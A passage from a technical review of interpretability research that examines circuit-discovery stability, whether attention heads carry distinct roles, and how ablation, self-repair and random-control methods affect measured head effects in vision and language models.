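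Redundancy alone wouldn't make circuits vary between runs. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm tests connections in a fixed order, so it would drop the same one of two exact duplicates every time unless something else changed. Żukowska and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in selection can compound during a search, and they found that overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128. The number of duplicates in a model doesn't depend on the sample size, so noise must play some part.

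### Separating redundancy from instability

Testing a circuit on photographs from another run wouldn't settle the matter, because it should work on them under either explanation. It would be more informative to separate the connections that all runs share from each circuit's extra ones:

| Test | If the extras are duplicates | If the extras are noise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the shared core | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy hardly changes |
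| Add one circuit's extras to the core | Accuracy recovers | Little left to recover |
| Remove both circuits' extras from the intact model | Far more damage than the two separate removals added together | About the sum of the two separate removals |

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran tests similar to the first two on five language models, using a simple copying task. They extracted circuits under five conditions that differed in how common the words were. Circuits from the same condition had similarities of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model, but performed almost equally well on one another's data. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions kept only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections specific to any one condition raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 on the others, while adding random connections raised it by 1.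 These condition-specific connections therefore seem largely interchangeable, as redundancy predicts.

This makes redundancy in vision transformers more plausible but doesn't establish it. Different circuits also aren't always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* compared circuits from different reasonable analysis settings and found almost no agreement in how they behaved (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

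Another test, from Chen and colleagues, runs the search in both directions. Vi-CD starts with the photograph and removes information. The reverse search starts with the inpainted copy and restores information one connection at a time. Restoring either of two duplicates raises the score, so the reverse search finds both. Connections found only in the reverse search are therefore likely duplicates, if the two searches use matching thresholds.

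Researchers can also improve the method and check whether circuits become more stable in the same model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, did this by changing how EAP-IG scores connections. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well, so some of EAP-IG's variation must have come from the method. But better scores may not remove all of it, because *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found variation in GPT-2 small even when it measured effects exactly. It attributes this variation to the later selection steps turning small fluctuations into different circuits.

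For images, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports similarities above 0.95 between the circuits found in different runs, even for the least stable of 100 ImageNet classes. Each run randomly left out different examples from the same dataset, which is an easier test than sampling new photographs. Stable results also wouldn't show that the model has no duplicate circuits, since a method can be stable because it always chooses the same duplicate.

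A third possibility is that the circuit depends on which photographs are in the sample. Wu and colleagues found different circuits for the same grammatical task when sentences were worded differently, in some cases with almost no overlap. Similarly, a model may recognise a flying gull and a swimming gull through different connections, in which case a sample with more flying gulls would give a different circuit. Finding a circuit for each photograph separately and checking whether the circuits fall into groups would test this.

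### Steering against printed words

Żukowska and colleagues also used Vi-CD to find circuits for typographic attacks in OpenCLIP, with 13 words that fooled the model well. The paired pictures here were the same photograph with and without the word. They didn't delete heads, as Dyslexify does, but subtracted only the part of a component's output that points in the direction of the text. If $h_p$ is the output at patch $p$ and $v_p$ is the average difference that adding text makes there, the steered output is

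$$h_p'=h_p-\alpha\,\max(0,c_p)\,v_p,\qquad c_p=\frac{h_p\cdot v_p}{\|v_p\|^2+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table shows results for three ways of adding the text.

| | Large text | Many small texts | Text along the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
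| Accuracy on clean pictures | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the intervention strength that reduces attack success by 90%, so that drop is less impressive than it looks. The loss of accuracy on clean pictures is more informative. It was only 1.2 points for large text, but 7.2 points for text along the border. For large text, the intervention also restored about two thirds of the accuracy lost on attacked pictures.

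The random control supports the choice of connections. Steering the same number of random connections reduced attack success much less than steering the circuit, although it harmed accuracy about as much as strength increased. When the random connections came only from outside the circuit, attack success rose in some settings and didn't fall until general performance was already deteriorating.

This is good evidence that the circuits contain components that pass on text. It is less clear whether the individual connections matter, because an appendix describes the subtraction as acting on the sending component's output. If this changes what every later component receives, the experiment tests whole sending components rather than individual connections. That difference can have a large effect on accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of the components in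 their shared core, accuracy was 22 to 85 points higher than when they kept only the selected connections.

A further test steered circuits for three weapon classes while the model matched photographs with captions, some of which had weapon-related words added. Without steering, the model wrongly ranked an altered caption near the top for 11.7% of the photographs. Steering the weapon circuits reduced this to between 4.9% and 5.7%. Steering random connections reduced it to about 9%, which is roughly 40% of the same improvement. The remaining improvement suggests that the circuits carry information related to weapons, but testing whether they are selective would also require steering circuits for unrelated classes, such as churches.

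### Individual heads in the circuits

The appendices provide little evidence that individual heads have stable roles. In both models, connections that start at attention heads were much less stable than others, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs. The overall similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 therefore overstates how consistently Vi-CD selects these connections. The search also produces only a list of connections, which does not show what any head supplies.

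Heads may still be stable when their connections are not. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' language models, most of the connections specific to one condition also involved attention, but nearly all the heads known to do the copying were in the shared core. In the largest model, the core included all 25 heads with the characteristic copying pattern. Żukowska and colleagues' typographic circuits would allow a similar check. If circuits from different samples kept starting at the same text-reading heads, those heads would have a stable place in the circuit even if their connections to later layers varied.

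## Whether the head is the right unit of analysis

Researchers searching for circuits divide a head's influence by which later component receives it. They can also divide the head's output. In a ViT-B, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers at every position, 768 in all, before the layer's output matrix combines them. A head's 64 numbers share the same attention weights, but training doesn't force them to carry one kind of information.

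A role could belong to a whole head, so that one head supplies information about water and nothing else. It could also belong to a direction within a head. One head might then supply information about water along one direction and about lettering along another, and removing the head would remove both. Or a role could be spread across heads. Six heads might each supply a small part of the information about water, and none would look like a water head when examined alone.

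### How evenly heads contribute

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, present the strongest evidence against roles for whole heads. Their method, CODEC, estimates contributions from gradients instead of removing anything. If $y$ is the probability of the model's top class and $h_j$ is one of the 768 numbers, its contribution is

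$$C_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ moves the input gradually from a baseline image to the real picture. This technique is called integrated gradients, and Melander and colleagues approximate the integral with 10 steps. They add up each number's contributions over all positions, then add up the 64 results within each head. This gives 12 contributions per layer for every picture.

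To measure how concentrated these are, they use the Hoyer sparsity index. For $n$ contributions $c_1,\dots,c_n$, its standard form is

$$H(c)=\frac{\sqrt n-\dfrac{\sum_i|c_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}}{\sqrt n-1}.$$

If all 12 heads contribute 1, the fraction in the numerator is $12/\sqrt{12}=\sqrt{12}$, so the index is 0. If a single head contributes and the others add nothing, the fraction is 1 and the index is 1. Other cases fall in between:

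| Contributions of the 12 heads | Hoyer index |
|---|---|
| All equal | 0 |
| One twice as large as each of the others | 0.04 |
| One five times as large as each of the others | 0.32 |
| Three equal, nine zero | 0.70 |
| One alone | 1 |

For comparison, Melander and colleagues randomly divided the 768 numbers into 12 groups of 64 and computed the same index. The real heads scored slightly higher than the random groups, but the difference was well within the variation across pictures. They concluded that heads are "minimally specialized" and that the contributing dimensions are spread across them.

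The test could have detected a layer in which one or two heads made most of the contribution. Suppose 77 of the 768 numbers, about a tenth, contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. The index for the 12 heads is about 0.08 if the 77 are scattered at random, and 0.93 if they fill one head and part of a second. The result is good evidence that contributions within a layer of this model aren't usually concentrated in one or two heads.

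Melander and colleagues also point out that the index is much lower for heads than for individual dimensions, where it sometimes exceeds 0.5. This comparison adds little, because adding up 64 numbers evens out the differences between them. The 77 scattered dimensions in the example have an index of 0.71 when counted individually.

### Equal contributions can carry different information

Variation between pictures is a poor test of whether the increase over random groups is real. If the index rose by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between pictures, it would fall on about three pictures in ten. But the standard error of the average over the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set would be only 0.0003, so the increase would almost certainly be real. It would still be small, and the case against specialisation depends on its size.

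A more serious problem is that the index measures how evenly heads contribute to one picture, not what they contribute. Suppose each of 12 heads adds 1 point to "gull" on a picture of a gull over water, so the index is 0. If the water is replaced with a car park and only head 7's contribution changes, all the information about the background comes from that head. The index of the 12 changes is 1, although the index of the 12 original contributions was 0. CODEC measured only contributions, not how they change when the background does.

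Conversely, a head that adds a large fixed bonus to every picture would raise the index without supplying any information. The index also doesn't record which head contributes most, so it can't distinguish a layer where the same head always dominates from one where one head dominates on birds and another on buildings.

Another weakness of the comparison with random groups is that it depends on the arbitrary coordinates used for each head's 64 numbers. Rotating these numbers and adjusting the output matrix to match changes neither the predictions nor the head's total contribution, but it does change the contributions of the individual numbers, and therefore the totals of the random groups. Suppose every head contributes 1 in total. If each head's contribution is spread evenly over its 64 numbers, every random group also totals 1, and the index is 0. If each head's contribution comes from a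 single number, some random groups get several of these numbers and others get none, and the index averages about 0.39. The index for the real heads is 0 in both cases. Repeating the random grouping after random rotations within each head would show how much the result depends on the coordinates.

Integrated gradients also don't measure what removing a head would do. Suppose the score is $\min(1,a+b)$, where heads A and B supply $a$ and $b$, and both rise together from 0 to 1 as the input changes from the baseline to the picture. Both heads raise the score until each reaches 0.5, after which the score stays at 1. Each head therefore gets a contribution of 0.5, but removing either one leaves the score at 1. CODEC usefully gives credit to duplicates that single ablations would miss, but if duplicates are common, contributions will look more evenly spread across heads than the effects of removing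 heads one at a time.

All of this concerns one ViT-B. Its heads may be less specialised than the heads in CLIP's late layers, since Balasubramanian and colleagues found signs that models trained on ImageNet spread information over more layers.

### Removing dimensions instead of heads

Melander and colleagues also ran ablations, but on selected dimensions rather than whole heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each picture's contributions as a combination of a few recurring patterns, or modes. For a given class, they took the mode whose strength best tracked that class and removed its leading dimensions, from 1% to 99% of the total. They compared the loss of accuracy on that class with the loss on a randomly chosen other class. They ran six trials per layer, each with ten target classes and ten pictures per class.

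The effect was weaker in attention blocks than in MLP blocks or the residual stream, partly because removing a layer's entire attention block lowered performance by only about 10%, which limits how far the two classes can differ. In the last few layers, the difference reached roughly half of that limit. Melander and colleagues repeated the procedure with modes learned from activations, the 768 numbers themselves. These modes tracked the classes more closely than the contribution modes did, but removing their dimensions had almost no selective effect.

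The ablations show that some sets of attention dimensions matter more for one class than for another. They don't show that these sets span multiple heads, because Melander and colleagues don't report how the selected dimensions were distributed over the 12 heads. The researchers also didn't remove whole heads for comparison. If most of the dimensions selected for a class came from one or two heads, the experiment would support the view that individual heads have roles.

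### Principal components of a head's output

Principal components avoid the problem of arbitrary coordinates. They are the directions in which a head's output vector varies most over a set of pictures, ranked by the amount of variation. Rotating the 64 numbers inside the head doesn't affect them. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, propose that a specialised head's role lies in a few of these components.

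They tested this on the 64 heads in the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L. For each head, they chose five phrases to describe the first component alone and compared them with the five that TextSpan chose for the whole output. For the "letters" head (layer 22, head 8), both lists consisted of phrases such as "A photo with the letter F". The similarity between the two lists was 4.9 standard deviations from the average similarity between TextSpan's phrases and the whole pool. For a "scenery" head in layer 20, it was 0.02 standard deviations from that average.

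Most heads were nearer to the scenery head. The similarity was more than two standard deviations from the average for 14 of the 64 heads and less than one for 29. Basile and colleagues conclude that the first component captures nearly all of some heads' roles, while other roles seem to be spread over several components. The components also explain less of the output in late layers, where most of the labelled heads are. In this model, the first component explains about half of the variation in a head's output in the earliest layers, but only about 10% in the last ones. In the last layer, it takes about 60 components to explain 99% of the variation, nearly as many as the head has dimensions.

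The letters head also shows that one head can have directions with different content. At the patch positions, its first component matched phrases such as "An irregular shape", and letters appeared only in the phrases for its second component. This evidence is only descriptive, because nobody removed either component to see what the model lost.

### What happened when the components were rescaled

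ResiDual, the method that Basile and colleagues built on this analysis, gives every component a weight $\lambda$ that can amplify, shrink or reverse it. If $X$ is a head's output, $\mu$ its average and $u_k$ its $k$-th principal component, the rescaled output is

$$X'=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\big(u_k\cdot(X-\mu)\big)\,u_k .$$

Setting every $\lambda_k$ to 1 leaves the variation in the output unchanged, and setting one to 0 removes its direction. Basile and colleagues computed the components on ImageNet, then trained the weights separately on each of ten datasets, keeping the model and class texts fixed. They rescaled only the heads' direct contributions. The table shows average accuracy for CLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP, another model trained on images and text.

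| What the weights rescale | BLIP | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 59% | 69% | 70% |
| Whole heads | 76% | 80% | 84% |
| Components of the final image vector | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| Components of each head | 86% | 90% | 91% |

Rescaling components within heads worked better than rescaling whole heads by 7 to 10 points, as we would expect if heads mix useful and harmful directions. But it also used many more trained weights, about 13,200 in OpenCLIP compared with 384 for whole heads. That is about 34 components per head, which is more than "a few". A fair control would train the same number of weights on random directions within each head. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from the extra weights and not from anything special about principal components.

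Rescaling whole heads also did no better overall than rescaling the components of the final vector, which ignores heads. The large gain over the intact model therefore isn't evidence that heads have roles. Much of it seems to come from adapting the model to each dataset with labelled pictures.

The results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, are better evidence that the boundaries between heads matter. OpenCLIP classified 41% of the pictures correctly. Applying a trained linear map to the final vector raised accuracy to 75%. ResiDual, which instead rescales the heads' components, reached 85% with about a fortieth as many weights as the linear map. The linear map receives only the sum of all the contributions, so it must treat a direction the same way whichever head it came from, while ResiDual can amplify a direction in one head and suppress it in another. ResiDual's higher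 accuracy suggests that some information about the digits is easier to separate before the model adds the heads' contributions together.

Even so, the trained weights show only what a modified model can use, which may not be what the original model relied on. The same is true of pruned and retrained networks.

### Evidence in favour of whole heads

Basile and colleagues also report a test that kept or removed each head's direct contribution as a whole. They ranked the heads in OpenCLIP by how closely each head's output followed the model's output in the directions of a dataset's class names. They kept the direct contributions of the top 5%, about 19 of 384 heads, and zeroed those of all other heads and MLP blocks. Average accuracy over the ten datasets was 73%, compared with 70% for the intact model and 33% when they kept 19 random heads instead. The random heads came from all layers, so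 this control was too easy to beat.

They kept mostly the same heads for similar datasets. Two sets of satellite pictures, EuroSAT and RESISC45, shared 17 of their 19 heads (a Jaccard similarity of 0.81), and two sets of digits, SVHN and MNIST, shared 12. MNIST and EuroSAT shared only one, about as many as two random draws of 19 from all 384 heads would share. Different heads are therefore useful for reading digits and for classifying satellite pictures, which is hard to explain if every head supplies a little of every kind of information.

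This supports selectivity at the level of heads without contradicting CODEC, because 19 heads can contribute fairly evenly on any one picture. The evidence would be stronger if Basile and colleagues had swapped the selections, keeping the digit heads and testing them on satellite pictures. It also seems weaker outside CLIP. In a supervised ViT-L, with averages of training pictures in place of the class texts, keeping 5% of the heads, selected in the same way, gave 52% accuracy on average, compared with 58% for the intact model.

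### Training heads to specialise

If ordinary training doesn't give heads clear roles, a different training objective might. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, trained DINOv2-style models so that different heads cover different parts of a picture. DINOv2 trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on altered versions of the same picture. Nozawa, Lin and Ng added two objectives to this:

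- The teacher receives only a random box cut from the picture. The student receives the whole picture, but its last layer keeps only the five heads, out of 16, that attend most to the box. The student has to match the teacher's output.
- The teacher receives the picture with the box hidden, and the student keeps the five heads that attend most to the area outside it.

In the resulting ViT-L, heads that had mostly attended to the centre of pictures now favoured different areas. Each head covered less of the picture, but together they covered nearly as much as before. The paper measures this with entropy, scaled so that a head attending evenly to the whole picture scores 1. The average for single heads fell from 0.88 to 0.75, while the entropy of their combined attention fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. The ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the model's output fell slightly, from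 82.6% to 81.8%.

In an image-search experiment, Nozawa and colleagues tested more than attention maps. For each object in a query picture, they kept only the two last-layer heads that attended most to the object's box, then searched for pictures containing the same kind of object. The table shows the share of relevant pictures among the top 100 results.

| | All heads | Two heads per object |
|---|---|---|
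| COCO, ordinary training | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| COCO, new training | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| PASCAL VOC, ordinary training | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| PASCAL VOC, new training | 72.4% | 75.8% |

Selecting heads added 3.2 and 3.4 points after the new training, compared with 1.0 and 1.4 without it. The selected heads therefore seem to pass on information about the region they attend to. But the experiment has no control with two random heads. The heads are also chosen afresh for every object, so the experiment doesn't test whether any particular head has a stable role. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that users could switch off individual heads to change what a model focuses on, but they didn't test this.

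The new objectives also select and drop whole heads during training, so training favours heads that are useful as units. The results suggest that training can push heads towards spatial roles with a small loss of accuracy. They don't show that heads are the natural unit in models trained in the usual way. A head that covers the top left of a picture also supplies whatever is there, rather than a particular kind of content such as colour or text.

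### How to tell the three possibilities apart

Matched pictures would allow a direct comparison of the three units. A researcher could take photographs with and without a printed word, record how each head's output changes, and use the average change to define a direction $u$ within one head or a joint direction across several. Removing a direction of length 1 from an output $o$ with average $\mu$ leaves $o-\big(u\cdot(o-\mu)\big)u$. The three possibilities predict different results:

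| What is removed | If roles belong to whole heads | If roles belong to directions within heads | If roles are spread across heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole head | The model loses the word and little else | The model loses the word and other information | The model can still read the word |
| One direction within a head | The model loses part of the information about the word | The model loses the word and little else | The model can still read the word |
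| One joint direction across heads | No better than removing the head | No better than removing the direction within one head | The model loses the word and little else |

Duplicate heads would complicate the comparison, because removing one would look like removing part of a role spread across several heads. Patching in a single head would distinguish the two cases, because it would restore the word if the head were a duplicate but not if it carried only a small part of a joint direction.

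The right unit may also differ between kinds of information. Removing whole text heads from CLIP hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary pictures, so removing only directions within those heads could do little better. Heads with mixed lists of phrases leave more room for improvement. A joint direction can combine parts of any head, so it will tend to fit the pictures used to find it better than a single head does, even if heads are the real units. The comparison should therefore test whether joint directions beat the best single head on new pictures.

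## How reliably a head's effect can be measured

The evidence for the role of any unit, whether a head, a direction or a group of heads, is a difference between two runs of the model. The size of that difference also depends on what replaces the unit's output, how later layers respond, what researchers compare the result with, and how they chose the unit. Researchers have studied these sources of error mostly in language models and in vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. The errors may be larger or smaller in image classifiers.

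### The replacement value

Suppose a head adds 2.0 points to the "gull" score on every image, give or take 0.2. Zero ablation lowers the score by about 2.0 points. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, 2.0, and changes the score by only about 0.2, so the head looks ten times less important. Both figures are correct, but mean ablation is usually the better test of a role because a constant contains no information about the picture. Mean ablation raises the score on some images and lowers it on others, and these changes can cancel out, so researchers should average the size of the change, ignoring its sign.

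Zero ablation also gives later layers an input unlike those in training. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used mean ablation for this reason. But the mean can be unnatural too. If a head produces one kind of output on pictures with text and another on pictures without, the average may resemble neither.

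Resample ablation uses an output that the head produced on another image, but it changes the output more than mean ablation does. If the squared distance from a head's output to its average output is $s^2$ on average, the squared distance between its outputs on two unrelated images is $2s^2$ on average. Resampling therefore moves the output about $\sqrt2$, or 1.4, times as far.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared resampling with mean ablation in an image classifier. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read the patches in order and keep a running summary. They replaced the outputs of whole blocks, not single heads. In the smallest model, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. The choice of method affected the size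 of the effects more than the ranking of the blocks, which hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). Resampling is also noisy. McGrath and colleagues found that the result in their language model varied a lot with the substitute prompt, so they averaged over 15 prompts.

The average depends on the images used to compute it. When Kousar and Zia ran MambaVision at a higher resolution, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.23 points more than a random change of the same size did. This difference disappeared when they reused the averages from the lower resolution. Computing the average on images from the same source and at the same resolution as the test images avoids this problem.

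### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a common scale for all these methods, based on experiments with language models. They take two matched inputs, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in one respect, and a component with outputs $a(x)$ and $a(x')$. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two outputs and $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$, then replacing the output on $x$ with a value $v$ is a dose of

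$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the head's output unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to its value for $x'$. Suppose the head from the example adds 2.2 points for a gull over water and 1.8 for the same gull over land. Then $m$ is 2.0, $\Delta$ is −0.4, and zero ablation is a dose of −10. Zero ablation removes the information about the water, but it also moves the output to 2.0 points below the midpoint, ten times as far below as the 0.2 points from replacing the water with land.

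Ahmad and colleagues argue that researchers who use zero, mean or resample ablation don't control the dose, because it depends on the data and differs from pair to pair. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but pairs with nearly equal outputs can get a very large one. Researchers can instead set the dose by moving the head's output in steps between its two real values and recording the prediction at each step.

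A large dose doesn't always put the model in an abnormal state, though. Suppose the head adds 2.11 and 2.09 points on another matched pair and averages 2.0 over the dataset. Mean ablation is also a dose of −10 here, even though 2.0 is an ordinary output for this head, because the formula compares the replacement only with the difference within one pair. Researchers should also compare the replacement with the range of outputs the head produces on real images. Zero, unlike 2.0, is ten times the usual deviation from the average.

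### When later layers react

If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and later layers restore 0.7 after its removal (self-repair), its total effect is 0.3. A study that measures only total effects would rank this head below one with a direct effect of 0.5 and no self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues found that when the output of one layer in a language model is replaced, later layers can partly compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the score of the most likely next word. The MLP blocks, many of which normally lower that score, lowered it less. The effect also appeared without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and could have taught the model to cope with missing parts.

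*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single heads rather than whole layers in the language model Pythia-1B, using the 2% of words on which each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP block after them, so the repair there must come from the final normalisation, which rescales the remaining contributions. Vision transformers also have a final normalisation.

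Ahmad and colleagues challenge the idea that other components step in after the damage. They argue that some components oppose the ablated one all the time, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. The two readings can give the same total effect:

| | Head | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, model intact | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Counterweight, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
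| Backup, model intact | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The score falls by 0.3 in both cases. With a counterweight, this total effect correctly describes the intact model, where the head and the counterweight together contribute 0.3. With a backup, it understates the head's contribution to the intact model, which is the full 1.0.

To tell the two apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. The components they ablated were one or two neurons per model. For each later component $r$, they fitted a straight line to its contribution $E_r$ at different doses:

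$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the component opposes the ablated one. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. Earlier work on GPT-2 small, another language model, is partly consistent with these results. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated three heads that copy a name to the output and attributed 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally lower the predicted word's score.

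The straight lines are evidence against a backup that stays off until the damage passes some threshold, but they don't exclude one that takes over gradually. A component that contributes 0 in the intact model (a dose of 1) and 0.7 at a dose of 0 also has a slope of −0.7. Telling a backup from a counterweight therefore requires measuring the component's contribution in the intact model as well as the slope. Ahmad and colleagues found both backups, which contributed nothing in the intact model, and counterweights, which opposed the answer. On a second task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Two narrow tasks are little support for their claim that self-repair has a single explanation.

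A literature search found no study that measures self-repair for single heads in an image classifier. Such a study would compare each head's direct and total effects, and record the direct effects of all later components before and after removing that head.

Removing a single head can have little effect even without self-repair. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied heads in vision-language models that favour the answer suggested by prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating all 21 of these heads changed some answers, and for 85.5% of those answers no single ablation was enough. The paper treats this as compensation, but simple addition could also explain it. If the favoured answer leads by 3 points and each head adds 0.5, removing one head leaves the answer unchanged and removing all 21 reverses it, even if no other component reacts. In the experiment, ablating single heads reduced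 the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Measuring the lead as well as the answer would reveal such partial contributions.

Another remedy is to ablate many heads at once. Kim and colleagues removed random sets of heads from vision-language models and fitted a linear regression that predicts the score from which heads are present:

$$\hat\pi(x)=\sum_h\theta_h x_h+b .$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if not, and $\theta_h$ is its estimated contribution. In 80% of cases in the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing any single head accounted for no more than 5% of the score difference. In each of the ten models tested, the regression explained on average over 77% of the variation in the score. But it assumes that contributions are additive, so it would divide the credit between two duplicate heads without showing that they are duplicates.

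### Comparing a removal with random damage

Removing any component disturbs the network, so researchers have to show that the damage comes from losing its information. Kousar and Zia designed a control for this, called a size-matched null:

1. Mean-ablate a block and record the change $\Delta$ that this makes to its output at each position.
2. Shuffle the entries of $\Delta$ in a random order, the same for all images and positions, and add the result to the block's output instead. The change has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.
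3. Repeat with ten different shuffles and subtract the accuracy under real ablation from the average accuracy under the null. A positive difference means that losing the block's content hurts more than a random change of the same size.

They ran this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. As controls, they ablated each layer's whole attention block in two models without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T.

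| Model | Average accuracy loss per block | Blocks where real ablation was worse than the null | Blocks where the null was worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Ablating one attention block in MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other. Shuffled changes of the same size lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, so the drop from ablation shows only that the network is sensitive at that point, even though the block would be ranked most important in a standard analysis.

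The results for DeiT-Small matter more here because it is a plain vision transformer. Real ablation caused drops up to 4.2 points larger than the null did, so the damage from ablating some layers clearly depends on what those layers supply. In the first layer, however, real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the null a drop of 10.1. Shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small, which may be much harsher than ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore used a second null, which keeps every entry's size and randomly flips its sign. In MambaVision-T, both nulls led to the same overall conclusion.

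That first layer also distorts their summary measure, the content share, which compares the squared differences between real and null damage with the squared damage. Because the differences are squared, the first layer counts more than four times as much as the layer where real ablation was worse by 4.2 points, even though null ablation was the more damaging of the two in the first layer. DeiT-Small's score of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the damage comes from lost content.

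This null would need some adjustment for single heads. A head in a ViT-B can write to only 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so shuffling all 768 entries would move most of the change outside those 64. A random vector of the same length, drawn from the head's own 64 dimensions, would be a closer match.

Kousar and Zia also ablated blocks in groups, the closest thing to a self-repair test in an image classifier. Ablating the six attention blocks of MambaVision-T one at a time lowered accuracy by a total of 2.96 points, while ablating them together lowered it by 20.6. Shuffled changes lowered accuracy by a total of 3.1 points when applied one at a time and by 7.8 when applied together, even when the changes to different blocks stayed aligned with one another. The blocks therefore seem to make up for one another's missing content. But the experiment doesn't show whether later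 blocks changed their outputs in response, and it didn't test individual heads.

### How many random heads to compare with

The more common control removes randomly chosen heads. These should match the tested heads in number and layer, because late heads have larger direct effects. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) matched its random sets in this way, drawing ten that excluded the selected heads but had the same number of heads in each layer. In the language model Mistral-7B, reversing the outputs of eight heads linked to country names lowered performance on questions about countries more than on other questions. Reversing the random sets had no significant effect.

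*Head Pursuit* also tested heads chosen by a simpler method, and intervening on them harmed performance on both kinds of question equally. A comparison with random heads alone would not have revealed this lack of selectivity. Even in the paper's experiments with images, the heads are in the language part of systems such as LLaVA, not in the image encoder, so the paper is a useful model for designing controls but doesn't provide evidence about heads in vision transformers.

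Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show that comparing selected heads with a single random set can be misleading. They selected 12 sets of 100 heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention the heads gave to the relevant part of a picture. In one test, they forced a set to attend to either the right or the wrong part and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while single layer-matched random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84, so a comparison with just one random set would depend heavily on which one was drawn. None of the selected sets stood out when each was compared with 20 random sets.

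A second test gave a clearer result. Kadir and Sonntag stopped each set of heads from attending to the picture at all. For two of the sets, the probability of the right answer fell by about 0.12 more on pictures that showed the answer than on pictures that didn't. This difference was close to zero for the 250 random sets, and all of them were below both selected sets. The difference was at most 0.025 for sets chosen to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. Heads selected in the same way can therefore fail one causal test and pass another.

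The number of random sets of heads needed depends on the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated its random control with eight more sets in two language models. In OLMo 1B, the results varied by only about one percentage point, so the original set was representative. In Pythia 1B, the results depended mostly on which heads were in the set.

For a single head in a ViT-B, there is also a hard limit. If $b$ of $R$ random controls do at least as well as the tested head, the p-value is

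$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

A layer of 12 heads has only 11 controls for any one head, so $p$ can't fall below 1/12, or 0.083. Comparing a head only with others in its layer therefore can't show that its effect is significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers would need to add heads from neighbouring layers, random changes of the same size, or more models as controls.

### Choosing heads and testing them

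Testing 144 heads at the 5% level yields about seven false positives (144 × 0.05 = 7.2) if none of the heads matters. The standard remedy is a stricter threshold. The Holm correction ranks the p-values in ascending order and compares the first with 0.05/144 (about 0.00035), the second with 0.05/143, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

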